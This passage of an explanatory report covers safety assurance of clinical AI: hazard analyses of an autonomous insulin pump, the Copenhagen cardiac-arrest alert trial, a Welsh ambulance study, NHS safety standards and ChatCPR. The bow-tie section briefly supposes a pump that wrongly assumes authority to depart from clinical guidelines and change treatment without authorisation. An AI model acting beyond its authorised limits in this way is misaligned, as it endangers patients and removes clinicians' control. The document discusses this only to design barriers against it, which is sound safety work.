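The investigators of the Tempe crash worked backward from a death, but analysts can also look for hazards before a device exists, when its design is still easy to change. A British research project called SAM did this for an AI-controlled infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. According to the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, the project focused on the clinical system rather than the technology itself. The team came from the university, the Royal Derby Hospital, a human factors consultancy, and the health service's technology body, NHS Digital.

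Medication errors were the main reason for the project. *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in England, which cause more than 700 deaths. Errors in giving a drug are about five times as likely when it goes into a vein. A pump that checked the drug and adjusted its own rate might prevent some of these errors and save nurses time.

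Nobody had built such a pump, and the team studied a single intensive care unit, mostly through workshops and interviews. Qualitative work like this can show which hazards are possible, but not how often they would occur.

### The unit, the patient and three versions of the pump

The unit belongs to an English teaching hospital and treats about 1,300 patients a year. *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that it has 16 beds, while *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) reports 20. There is generally one nurse per patient. Doctors prescribe on paper charts, and nurses program each pump with a rate, a time and a dose. The pumps already contain a drug library that limits what a nurse can enter. Patients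 typically receive 6 to 12 infusions at once, and the sickest can have as many as 20.

The team imagined one patient on this unit, a 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes and sepsis caused by pneumonia. The patient needs insulin through a vein to control blood sugar. Too little leaves the sugar high, and too much can push it dangerously low. The interview study compares three ways of giving the insulin:

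| Version | Setting up the infusion | Changing the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (current practice) | The nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, programs the pump and starts it | The nurse reviews blood sugar results and adjusts the rate according to the clinical protocol |
| Automated | Barcodes confirm the patient, nurse, prescription and syringe. The pump then programs itself and starts without a final human confirmation | The pump follows a set protocol and calls the nurse only if something in the records, such as a steroid prescription, suggests the protocol will not work |
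| Autonomous | As above, and the system also chooses the protocol that best fits the patient | The pump reads blood sugar continuously from a sensor in a central vein, learns how the patient responds and adjusts the rate within set limits |

The team chose insulin because most people understand blood sugar and the protocol is fairly simple, but a member of the hospital's education staff quickly listed complications. Steroids and adrenaline both affect blood sugar. Staff may start feeding the patient and then stop because of vomiting. Some of the patient's other drugs come dissolved in dextrose, a sugar.

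Sujan, Furniss and colleagues also placed the pumps on a scale from 0 to 5, adapted from the one for self-driving cars. Today's smart pumps are at level 2. A level 5 pump starts from a clinical guideline and modifies the guideline as it learns from the patient's response.

### FRAM: how ordinary variation combines

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) describes a system as a set of functions, which are activities such as ordering a drug or flushing a line. The analyst asks how each function varies on an ordinary day and how that variation affects other functions.

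Erik Hollnagel based the method on four principles. Success and failure have the same source, because the adjustments that usually get a job done occasionally lead to a bad outcome. People have to make these adjustments, since they are short of time and information and no procedure covers everything. In a system with many links, nobody can predict exactly what will happen. Small variations in several functions can reinforce one another until they have a large effect, which Hollnagel calls functional resonance.

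Every function has six aspects. For a doctor's order for insulin, an analyst might fill them in like this:

| Aspect | Meaning | Ordering insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | A high blood sugar result |
| Output | What it produces | An order that gives the drug, dose and rate |
| Precondition | What must be true before it can begin | A doctor has assessed the patient |
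| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The doctor's time and the prescription chart |
| Control | What guides or limits it | The unit's insulin protocol |
| Time | When it must happen, or how long it can take | Before the current infusion runs out |

The analyst then looks for couplings, where the output of one function becomes an aspect of another. The insulin order is an input to programming the pump and a control on the double check, because the second nurse compares the infusion with the order. A vague order therefore weakens both the programming and the check that should catch a programming error.

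Furniss and colleagues built their model in roughly monthly workshops between September 2018 and May 2019, and walked through the process on the unit twice. Only four of the model's 38 functions concern ordering the drug, but ordering was one of the three areas with the most variation, along with giving the drug and double-checking it.

Ideally, the nurse works from a complete written prescription. Furniss and colleagues found several reasons why one may be missing or incomplete. In an emergency, a doctor who is inserting a line into the patient gives the order aloud and writes it up afterward. An infusion may run out while the doctor is on another ward, so the nurse continues it and expects an order to follow. Sometimes the doctor writes only "fluids". The nurse then has to decide whether to find the doctor or proceed, and weighs how potent the drug is, how urgently the patient needs it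 and how far away the doctor is. After a verbal order, somebody also has to make sure that the doctor writes it up, a task that the written procedure does not include.

Double checks vary for similar reasons. A second registered nurse should check each infusion before it starts, but that nurse also has a patient who should not be left alone. A trainee giving a high-risk drug gets a thorough check, while an experienced nurse giving a low-risk one may get a quick confirmation, sometimes after the infusion has started. Some infusions are not checked.

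These habits could combine to harm a patient during a single infusion. Suppose a busy doctor orders insulin aloud and leaves out the rate. The nurse enters the usual rate, and a colleague watching another patient glances at the pump and agrees. Neither knows that someone has just stopped the patient's feed, which makes the usual rate too high. The patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low, even though each person has done something that works on most days.

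A designer who knew only the official procedure might build a pump that won't run without a written prescription. Furniss and colleagues warn that this could be disastrous in urgent cases. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues propose a pump that prompts for an electronic order but has a manual override, and that keeps reminding the doctor to complete the order. This is a sensible compromise, but a hospital would have to watch how often staff used the override, because if it became routine, the pump would often run without the information in the order.

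The FRAM study has some limits. The clinicians who supplied the information were members of the project, and one nurse was more closely involved than the rest. Most of the evidence is therefore what staff said about their work in meetings, which may differ from what an observer would see. The team also chose not to judge whether a variation was good or bad, and excluded ordinary slips from the analysis, because they feared that the usual search for errors would distract from the reasons people adjust their work.

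### SHERPA: going through a task step by step

The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) covers those slips. The analyst starts with a hierarchical task analysis, which divides a goal such as "give the insulin" into subtasks and then into single steps. The analyst then classifies each step by type, such as an action, a check or a communication, and each type has a list of possible errors. For example, a person might omit an action or perform it on the wrong object. For each realistic error, the analyst records its consequences, whether a later step would reveal it, how likely and how serious it is, and what might prevent it.

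At Derby, a consultant anaesthetist, an intensive care nurse and a pharmacist helped analyse the current process. The team then mapped the process with the autonomous pump in place and interviewed ten more clinicians about the pump's likely effects.

Nurses label the syringe when they prepare some drugs. A nurse who puts a correct label on the wrong syringe has done the right thing to the wrong object. This could happen on the unit with morphine and midazolam, a sedative, because nurses draw both into syringes themselves. If a nurse swaps the labels, the patient receives each drug at the rate meant for the other. Both liquids are clear, so a nurse who looks at the syringes later is unlikely to notice.

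The analyst also considers performance-influencing factors, the conditions that make an error more or less likely. For labelling, these might include tiredness, interruptions and having two unlabelled syringes on the same tray. Identifying them often leads to a remedy, such as labelling each syringe before filling the next. The unit already bought several high-risk drugs, including insulin, ready to administer, so nurses did not have to make them up.

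The swapped label matters even more for an automated pump. A barcode scanner reads the label but does not check what is in the syringe, so a wrong label can still match the prescription, and the pump then starts the infusion without human confirmation. Barcodes would prevent many errors that people make when they compare numbers or type them into a pump, but they would not prevent this one, and fewer people would have a chance to notice it.

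SHERPA works best when each step has a correct version that errors can be defined against. It is less helpful when a nurse has a dozen infusions to give, too few lines into the patient, and some drugs that cannot share a line. Furniss and colleagues found that nurses sometimes gave a short, less important infusion first to get it out of the way, or ran a drug faster than normal to free a line. They might also use an access point in poor condition if a delay seemed more dangerous. A list of error types would classify some of these choices as errors without explaining why a competent nurse made them.

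### Bow-tie analysis: one event and its barriers

For the rest of the analysis, the team used NHS Digital's SMART approach and bow-tie diagrams. A bow-tie diagram has one hazardous event in the middle. Its causes are on the left, each with the barriers that should stop it from leading to the event. Its consequences are on the right, with the measures that could prevent or reduce them.

The autonomous pump is supposed to adapt treatment to the patient within limits that clinicians have set. SAM's example of an event is a pump that wrongly assumes it has the authority to depart from clinical guidelines, and so may adapt treatment in a way that nobody has authorised.

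On the left of the diagram, one cause might be a software update that widens the range in which the pump can adjust the dose. A barrier would be to test each new version against the approved limits before it reaches a patient. Another cause might be a mistake in the patient's record that leads the system to select the wrong protocol. As a barrier, the pump could display the protocol and wait for a clinician to confirm it. On the right, the most urgent consequence is very low blood sugar, which can cause seizures and brain damage. An alarm for rapidly falling blood sugar, regular checks by the nurse and glucose at the bedside would make serious harm less likely.

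The diagram makes gaps easy to see, because a cause with no barrier stands out. It shows less clearly when barriers depend on each other. The confirmation, the regular checks and the response to the alarm would be three boxes, but the same nurse might be responsible for all of them, and an emergency at the next bed could remove all three defences at once. An analyst who had also used FRAM would be more likely to notice this, because FRAM treats the nurse's other work as part of the system.

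### What each method found and missed

| Method | What the analyst examines | What it can reveal about the pump | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAM | Ordinary variation in linked activities | A pump that insists on a written order could delay urgent treatment | Slips and equipment faults, which this team left out on purpose |
| SHERPA | Possible errors at each step of a task | A swapped label could pass the barcode check | Conflicts between goals, and the reasons why people depart from a procedure |
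| Bow-tie | The causes and consequences of one event | An unauthorised change to treatment may have too few barriers | Events that nobody thought to put in the middle, and barriers that fail together |

None of the methods tests whether the pump's software gives the right amount of insulin. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues describe an AI system for managing sepsis that shows why such testing matters. Its developers found that mortality was lower on average when clinicians' decisions matched the system's recommendations. Critics who examined the algorithm's behaviour then pointed out that it had apparently learned not to treat very ill patients, a problem that a diagram of the ward would not have revealed.

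A test of the pump's software could have the opposite weakness. Developers might run the software on thousands of simulated patients and measure how long each patient's blood sugar stayed in range. If every simulated patient had a complete and correct prescription, the test would not reveal the problem with verbal orders.

### What patients, staff, developers and regulators thought

The researchers also interviewed 26 people between May and November 2019. Four had been patients in intensive care, 13 worked at the hospital, five were technology developers and four worked in regulation or standards. Each interview lasted 20 to 45 minutes and used the insulin scenario. The researchers coded the transcripts and sorted the views into five groups: benefits and drawbacks, interaction with the AI, safety assurance, regulation and the investigation of incidents. These groups largely follow the interview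 questions.

People in every category thought that AI could reduce errors, for example when a tired clinician has to calculate a dose. Nobody was hostile to AI in general. One patient said that many people will accept whatever the National Health Service (NHS) recommends, which suggests that some of the goodwill came from trust in the NHS and had little to do with the pump. All four patients valued the company of nurses and did not want machines to replace it.

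Staff were less sure that the pump would save time. An intensive care nurse said that adjusting a pump takes seconds and that nurses do it while doing something else for the patient. Others feared losing skills such as dose calculation, which they would need if the system failed. A developer compared the nurse's new job to monitoring a nuclear power plant from a control room, the kind of work that Bainbridge had warned about in 1983.

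Developers and regulators agreed more than one might expect about assurance and regulation. Both considered the existing rules for medical devices a good start, and one interviewee guessed that about 80% of current practice would carry over to AI. The main difficulty was a pump that continues to learn after approval. One solution is to lock the algorithm, train a separate copy on new data and release that copy after testing. Another is for the developer and the regulator to agree in advance on a range of minor changes that need no new approval. A locked algorithm is easier to check, but any fault that doctors discovered would remain until the next release.

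The developers also saw a practical obstacle to monitoring a learning pump. Manufacturers would need a steady supply of clinical data, but they have little contact with hospitals after a sale and often hear from them only when something goes wrong. Nobody had settled who owns the data or who should pay for it.

The sharpest worry was about blame. Several interviewees liked that the pump would record everything it did, because investigators would not have to depend on people's memories. But hospital staff and a developer suspected that clinicians would still be held responsible by default. One nurse imagined a patient dying because a pump had stopped delivering noradrenaline, a drug that keeps up blood pressure, and wondered how the explanation would sound at an inquest: "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?"

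The criminal case after the Tempe crash, in which only the operator was convicted, suggests that the nurse had reason to worry. A complete log could make things worse, because an unanswered alarm would look like neglect even if the pump had raised dozens of false alarms that day. Investigators would need to see the false alarms too, and they would need the manufacturer's help. Sujan and colleagues heard that companies might delay an investigation to protect their reputation or their valuable training data.

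There were too few interviewees for the number who held a view to show how popular it is. A clinician on the project approached the patients and staff, which may have favoured people comfortable with the idea. The interviews are more useful for identifying hazards. For instance, the nurse's remark about adjusting pumps points to a drawback of automation that a study of time savings could easily miss.

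### Handing control back to a person

However good the pump is, it will sometimes have to hand over control because it cannot manage a patient. Sujan and colleagues divide the design of this handover into four questions: when to hand over, to whom, what information to pass on, and how.

Even in the insulin scenario, it is difficult to decide when the pump should call a nurse. A member of the education staff described a patient whose protocol allows up to four millilitres of insulin solution an hour. The pump has reached that limit, but after 15 minutes the patient's blood sugar is still 25, roughly five times a normal reading. It is unclear whether the pump should increase the rate to six, eight or twelve, or call someone. Sujan and colleagues would like the pump to predict when it is about to lose control and call the nurse before that happens. Blood sugar changes slowly compared with traffic,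 so a pump could give far more warning than the fifth of a second that Uber's operator received.

But early warnings will include more false alarms, and intensive care already has many. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, cite a study that counted an average of 45.5 alarms per patient per hour. Infusion pumps produced 9.6% of them, or about four an hour, and only about one in 13 pump alarms (7.6%) was meaningful. Nurses will have learned that pump alarms can usually wait, so a request to take over has to be rare and should look or sound different from a routine alarm.

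The bedside nurse is the obvious person to call, but may be on a break or helping with an emergency. Colleagues cover for each other on this unit, so the system would need to track who is covering. It could also message a doctor elsewhere in the hospital, who may be better able to change the treatment but cannot see the patient.

Whoever takes over from the pump needs information as well as an alarm. In the project's example, the pump sounds an alarm and places an alert in the patient's electronic record. The nurse can see why the pump raised the alarm, how much insulin it has given and what it predicts will happen next, so they can start treating the patient without first working out what the pump has been doing.

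Designers also have to decide what the pump should do if nobody answers its call. The US FDA's guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) offers some help. It covers devices that adjust treatment automatically from the patient's own measurements, including insulin systems. As the consultancy RegDesk summarises it, a fallback mode is the state such a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating. In the insulin example, however, the pump is working properly but the patient is not responding to the insulin, so designers need a separate rule for an unanswered call.

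No single fallback rule is safe for every drug. If blood sugar is falling, the pump should probably stop the insulin, because keeping the last rate would be dangerous when sugar is already low. Stopping noradrenaline could make the patient's blood pressure collapse within minutes, so keeping the last rate might be safer for that drug. Clinicians would have to choose the fallback for each drug in advance, and the pump would have to keep calling more people until somebody came.

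### Keeping the nurse aware of the patient

A nurse can take over more quickly with good situation awareness, which adjusting the pumps currently helps to build. The nurse who doubted the time savings said that pump checks are part of assessing the patient. During a check, the nurse also looks at and talks to the patient, and can sometimes tell that the day will go badly before any number changes. An autonomous pump would remove one of the occasions for doing this.

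The interviewees wanted alerts and continuous feedback to make up for the loss. Sujan, White and colleagues add that the pump also needs up-to-date information, since it cannot adjust for a meal or a new drug that is missing from its data. On-screen feedback only partly replaces the old routine, because a nurse can read it without looking at the patient. A hospital might therefore want to keep some regular bedside checks even if the pump no longer requires them.

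Feedback is also meant to counter automation bias. In another of the project's examples, a patient with sepsis needs tighter control of blood sugar than usual. The pump has previously managed septic patients well but does not detect this patient's need. It displays an explanation of its decision, and a nurse who has learned about the pump's weaknesses spots the mistake. The project also proposes an "uncertainty marker". If the pump calculates a 70% chance that it should move the patient to a different insulin scale, it makes the change and marks the decision as uncertain.

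Sujan and colleagues acknowledge doubts about how well this would work, calling the evidence for explanations and similar safeguards far from clear. They also cite a study of automated cars in which drivers received training and specific instruction about the system's limits, but within a week were spending most of their time on their phones or reading. Staff could come to ignore the uncertainty markers, as they do other alarms, if the markers appeared several times a day and the pump usually turned out to be right.

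Training is still one of the project's six recommendations to developers, healthcare providers and regulators. The project advises clinicians to maintain their core skills and learn the limits of AI, and suggests that hospitals consider creating specialist roles, such as a nurse trained to manage AI systems. The FDA's draft guidance was more specific, advising manufacturers to let trainees experience complacency, loss of situation awareness and a failure of the automation, according to FDA Law Blog's *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*. Trainees who miss a simulated failure may remember it better than a warning in a manual, but it is unclear whether the effect would last through months of uneventful shifts.

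### Tests since the project

Nobody appears to have tested the project's recommendations on the device they were written for. In March 2026, Mamdani and colleagues, a panel of hospital pharmacists and specialists in health information technology, knew of no AI algorithm in use in a smart pump. Many hospitals also lack the connections such an algorithm would need. By 2021, only 9 to 15% of US hospitals had linked their pumps to electronic patient records, and without that link the pump could not access a steroid prescription.

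Parts of the scenario exist. In *Continuous Glucose Monitoring–Guided Insulin Infusion in Critically Ill Patients Promotes Safety*, Giovannetti, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 35 intensive care patients whose continuous glucose readings went into a computer calculator for insulin infusions, and reported benefits for safety, time and staff satisfaction. The study was small and retrospective, and it concerned a calculator rather than a pump that learns and sets its own rate. For drugs that raise blood pressure, a 2026 review, *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, describes systems that give advice, systems that ask a clinician to confirm each change, and systems that act alone with an emergency override. It concludes that all current systems need human supervision.

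The project's predictions about people remain largely untested. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review from June 2026, found that the studies it covered seldom mentioned loss of skills or difficulty taking over from automation, and that none had evaluated these problems systematically by following clinicians forward in time. Safety assurance does not seem to have changed much either. Preston, Sujan and Habli write in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (2025) that it still often takes a narrow view of the technology and concentrates on measures such as overall performance.

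*Beyond blood glucose targets* (2026), a study of several French intensive care units, recorded 2,575 deviations by staff from glucose protocols, a rate of 24.9%. It also found that severe low blood sugar was more common in patients with tight targets, so the nurse in the project's sepsis example might be wrong to insist on tighter control. A trial of an autonomous pump would have to compare the pump's deviations with those nurses already make, and find out which harmed patients.

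## AI that listens for cardiac arrest in emergency calls

Copenhagen's ambulance service had a working AI system to test, unlike the hospital in the pump study. The system alerts emergency dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests, and researchers there evaluated it in a randomised trial.

A patient in cardiac arrest collapses because their heart has stopped, so someone else always makes the call. The dispatcher can talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), mainly chest compressions, but must first recognise the arrest from what a frightened person says on the phone. Dispatchers miss about a quarter of arrests. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and Habli, 2022) cites an estimate that each minute of delay before defibrillation reduces the chance of survival by 10%.

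### How the Copenhagen trial worked

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes the system's two parts. A neural network transcribes the call, and a classifier estimates from the transcript whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. The classifier updates its estimate every second, using everything the caller and dispatcher have said so far. When the estimate passes a set threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen, with no explanation of what triggered it.

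*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The service covers 1.8 million people, and its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training. Whenever the model flagged a call, a random number program determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. If the alert was hidden, the software recorded when it would have appeared. The same dispatchers therefore handled both groups of calls, and could not tell a call with a hidden alert from one that the model had not flagged.

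Dispatchers were free to ignore an alert. If they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board immediately. Under the protocol, dispatchers were also supposed to ask the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, according to *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), a later analysis that two of the trial's researchers helped write.

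The service received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the model processed only 169,049 because its servers were too small and repeatedly went down. It flagged 5,847 calls, of which 5,242 entered the trial. Blomberg and colleagues excluded 4,588 of these, mostly because the national cardiac arrest registry showed no arrest. That left 654 confirmed arrests for the main comparison. Reviewers who did not know which group a call was in listened to the recordings to find when the dispatcher recognised the arrest.

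| Outcome | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | .15 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes | .90 |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | .47 |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | .82 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. For recognition, the published counts give a 95% confidence interval from about 2 percentage points worse with alerts to 7 points better, so a modest benefit is still possible. The researchers planned for 712 arrests, enough to detect a 10-point improvement, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, leaving only 9.5 points to gain. The trial could have detected the effect of near-perfect use of the alerts, but it could easily have missed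 an improvement of three or four points. The result for speed is clearer because the two groups were almost identical.

The model was about as accurate in live use as it had been in an earlier study on recorded calls. Its sensitivity, the share of real arrests that it flags, was 85.0% across the 1,110 confirmed arrests in the live calls it processed, compared with 84.1% on the recordings. Its specificity, the share of other calls that it correctly does not flag, was 97.4% in live use and 97.3% on the recordings. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of the same 1,110 arrests, but they saw alerts on some of these calls, so this figure does not quite represent people working alone. The model's accuracy did not produce a measurable improvement in what dispatchers did.

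### What a dispatcher can infer from an alert

Sensitivity takes no account of false alarms. A model that flagged every call would have a sensitivity of 100% and would be useless. Specificity does count false alarms, and 97.4% sounds high, but cardiac arrests are so rare that a small error rate among the other calls produces far more alerts than the arrests do. For every 10,000 emergency calls in Copenhagen:

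- about 66 concern a cardiac arrest, and the model flags 85.0% of them, or 56
- about 9,934 concern something else, and the model wrongly flags 2.6% of them, or 258
- the dispatchers therefore get 314 alerts, of which 56 are real, and 56 ÷ 314 = 17.8%.

This last figure is the positive predictive value, and it means that about 18 of every 100 alerts are correct. It matches the value Blomberg and colleagues published. When dispatchers suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time, so they had good reason to trust their own suspicion more than the alert.

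Even a correct alert usually adds little. In the trial, dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests, or about 16 of the 18 in every 100 alerts. Fewer than two alerts in 100 would therefore identify an arrest that the dispatcher would have missed. A dispatcher could work for months without seeing an alert make a difference, and would have no easy way of knowing when one had.

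Ignoring the alerts would still be a mistake. An alert raises the probability of cardiac arrest from about 1 in 150 to more than 1 in 6, and asking another question about breathing takes a few seconds. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had treated every alert as real, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 more emergency responses for each additional arrest recognised. This ratio is fairly low because about two-thirds of the false alerts came on calls that received the full response anyway. Whether the extra responses are worthwhile depends on how many ambulances are free, which varies by service and by time of day and week.

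### Why the alerts changed so little

Blomberg and colleagues attributed the result to dispatchers not complying with the alerts. Their data partly support this. In 22 of the 318 calls with a visible alert, the dispatcher never recognised the arrest. When dispatchers did recognise it, they took an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds from the moment it would have appeared in calls where it was hidden. Seeing the alert therefore seems to have barely changed how they handled the call.

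The data also support two explanations in which the dispatchers are not at fault. Dispatchers already recognised most of the arrests that the model flagged, and the model was on average only about 20 seconds ahead of them. If they had always followed its alerts, they would have saved those seconds, which matter in a cardiac arrest, but not minutes in the typical call. The lead was longer in some calls. Amann and colleagues note that in the earlier study the model sometimes identified an arrest minutes before the dispatcher.

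The role of false alarms is less certain. They may have led to habituation, the decline in attention to alerts that are repeated and seldom matter. Most alerts in the trial were false, but the trial does not show that this caused the weak response, because all the dispatchers worked with the same alert threshold. To test this, researchers would have to give some dispatchers a stricter threshold, with fewer false alarms but more missed arrests, and compare the groups' responses.

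Other possible reasons are untested. Amann and colleagues held four workshops with the people who had introduced the system and with specialists in medicine, computing and the social sciences. They suggested that dispatchers lacked trust in the system, perhaps because of the false alarms and because it did not show which words had triggered an alert or how confident it was. But they also cited experiments in which explanations did not make people more likely to follow a model and made its errors harder to notice. Blomberg and colleagues thought they should have given the dispatchers more training. More training or explanations of the alerts might help, but the trial did not vary either.

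The trial also had no group of dispatchers who had never used the system, so it cannot separate two possible effects of using it. Dispatchers might have learned from earlier alerts and become better at recognising arrests without one, which would make the alerts look less useful than they were. They might also have started to take a blank screen as reassurance that there was no arrest, a form of automation bias that would make the alerts look more useful than they were.

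### The Welsh ambulance study

Sujan and colleagues pointed out that the trial had measured outcomes without investigating why the dispatchers and the model did no better together. Their own study, ASSIST, examined the possible use of the same system by the Welsh Ambulance Service. It aimed to find out what staff thought about the system's safety and to build a clinical safety case for using it there.

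The Health Research Authority's public summary, *ASSIST*, lists the practical questions: how call centre staff would work with the AI, what training they would need, whether it would work with the service's other computer systems, and how the organisation would decide whether it was safe to use. The researchers planned to explore these in 15 to 20 telephone interviews with call handlers, paramedics, managers, IT staff and others. They would also ask how to investigate an incident that involved the AI.

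Wales differs from Copenhagen in ways that could affect the model. The ambulance service covers about 3 million people across a large and partly rural area, and some of them call in Welsh. The Danish developer, Corti, had trained the system on Danish, Swedish, and American and Australian English, and was still testing it on British English. There are few recordings of cardiac arrest calls in Welsh to train it on. Under the protocol, the developer is responsible for arguing, with evidence, that the system can handle these calls. Three Corti employees co-wrote the protocol, which gave the study access to the development process but is also a conflict of interest.

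The team finished its interviews and carried out a cognitive task analysis, which uses interviews to identify the hard judgements in a job and how experienced people make them. *Looking at the Safety of AI from a Systems Perspective* (Sujan, 2023) reports that callers may have a bad connection, speak little English, panic or contradict themselves. A close relative may be in denial about the patient's condition. Call handlers respond by calming the caller, listening for the patient's breathing in the background and rephrasing their questions, for example by asking whether the patient is "gulping for air like a fish out of the water".

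The Copenhagen result has several possible explanations. A bad line or a confused description makes the call harder for the dispatcher and probably also degrades the model's transcript, so the dispatcher and the model may tend to miss the same arrests. The model works from text, so it probably cannot use the sound of breathing as a dispatcher can. If a caller has mistaken gasps for breaths and said that the patient is breathing, a dispatcher who responds to an alert by repeating the question may get the same wrong answer. An alert that suggested a different question might be more useful. Researchers could test these ideas inexpensively in simulated calls.

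The interviews and task analysis also raised design questions. The AI could show a simple alert or a running commentary on what it had detected. The commentary would give the call handler more information for judging the AI's output, but also more to read during the call. The AI could also set the priority of the call or send the ambulance itself. Staff might ignore the AI if it raised many false alarms, or they might rely on it and lose some of their own skill. Sujan presents these as questions for designers, and the study did not measure how often such problems would occur.

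For the safety case, the team planned to carry out a hazard analysis of the whole service and turn the results into requirements for the model and its screen. Finally, it would test the system in simulated calls, measuring how quickly staff recognised an arrest and acted on it, their workload and their opinion of the system. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York reported that work on the argument had begun, and Preston and colleagues list the project as completed. However, the full interview results and the safety case do not appear to have been published. Only the protocol and short summaries are available, which are not enough to judge whether the argument succeeded.

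### The NHS clinical safety standards

The protocol bases its safety case on two NHS standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to organisations that deploy the software. They have legal force in England, although the study took place in Wales.

A manufacturer must assess the clinical risks of its product, appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documents. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists three: a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. The log tracks each hazard from discovery through risk evaluation, safeguards and later monitoring. The organisation buying the product can ask for these documents, and must then assess the risks of using it in its own setting. Corti, for example, would know how often its model raises false alarms, while the ambulance service would know how many staff are on duty at night and where phone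 coverage is poor.

On an emergency call, the hazard is a patient in cardiac arrest whom nobody is treating for one. A hazard log for the Welsh system might include these causes:

| Cause | Evidence about the risk | Possible safeguard | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server is down and the call handler takes the lack of an alert as reassurance | Copenhagen's system failed to process a quarter of calls | A sign on the screen that shows whether the system is running | Share of calls processed |
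| The call handler dismisses a correct alert | Dispatchers missed 22 of 318 arrests despite an alert | A prompt to ask about breathing in different words | Confirmed arrests that followed a dismissed alert |
| The caller speaks Welsh | Few recordings exist for training or testing | Tests on Welsh calls, and a notice to staff if the model cannot handle them | Missed arrests by language |

An accuracy test would reveal only the last of these, and only if the developer had included calls in Welsh. Copenhagen's dispatchers could not tell whether the system was running unless it raised an alert. This secrecy was necessary for a fair comparison in the trial, but it would be a hazard in everyday use.

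The standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* calls them legally required. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states more precisely that health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 would allow a future version to require compliance, including from IT suppliers.

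NHS England is revising both standards. All 11 focus groups it held in 2025 identified gaps that included the governance of AI. They also wanted better monitoring after installation and clearer consequences for organisations that do not comply. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026. Until NHS England issues new versions, a service in England that wants to install a cardiac arrest alert has to work from standards that NHS England itself says do not adequately address AI.

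### ChatCPR and the instructions that follow

Among the 336 Copenhagen arrests with a hidden alert, dispatchers failed to recognise 32 and recognised another 96 but did not start CPR instructions. Some of those 96 callers could not reach the patient, and others were health workers who may not have needed instructions. Even so, there may be more to gain from getting dispatchers to start instructions after they recognise an arrest than from improving recognition.

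ChatCPR, a free AI system from the University of California San Diego and its partners, gives CPR instructions. *An Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Instructor* (Desai, Majhail, Dredze and colleagues, JAMA Internal Medicine, 2026) describes the research. The researchers first tested six general-purpose AI models on simulated emergencies. According to UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, the models gave an average of 90% of the basic instructions, such as where to press, but only 70% of the more advanced ones, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions. The team then built ChatCPR to correct these failures, and it scored 100% on the same scenarios. That score is weak evidence by itself, because the developers had used those scenarios to decide what to fix.

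The better test used recordings of 12 real emergency calls in which a dispatcher had given CPR instructions. Reviewers compared the dispatcher's instructions with ChatCPR's, without knowing which was which. The dispatchers gave 85% of the basic instructions and 63% of the advanced ones, while ChatCPR gave 100% and 99%. Ayers, one of the study's leaders, writes in Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR* (2026) that it failed only one item, because it asked about responsiveness and breathing in the wrong order.

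This is a proof of concept on past calls, which the journal's indexing classes as a cross-sectional study. It shows that ChatCPR can produce more complete instructions than busy dispatchers do, but no caller heard those instructions. The people on the recordings were answering the dispatcher, so it is unknown how they would have answered ChatCPR or whether they would have followed it. The checklist also gives credit for each instruction, though a dispatcher may leave one out because the caller is panicking or is already doing it. The dispatcher had recognised the need for CPR in all 12 calls, so the study provides no evidence about missed arrests.

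The developers imagine people asking a phone's voice assistant for help, or dispatchers using ChatCPR as a prompt. A dispatcher would have to read its suggestions while listening to the caller, much as Copenhagen's dispatchers had to handle alerts. In an interview, Desai, Ayers and Horvat (*ChatCPR*, 2026) call for trials with real callers that measure how soon compressions start and whether more patients survive. Researchers have already run trials with live users on other medical AI, including an assistant for clinics in Kenya and chatbots for the public. Copenhagen's model had also beaten dispatchers on recorded calls before its trial, so although ChatCPR's scores are a good reason to run a trial, they don't reliably predict its result.

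## A language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics

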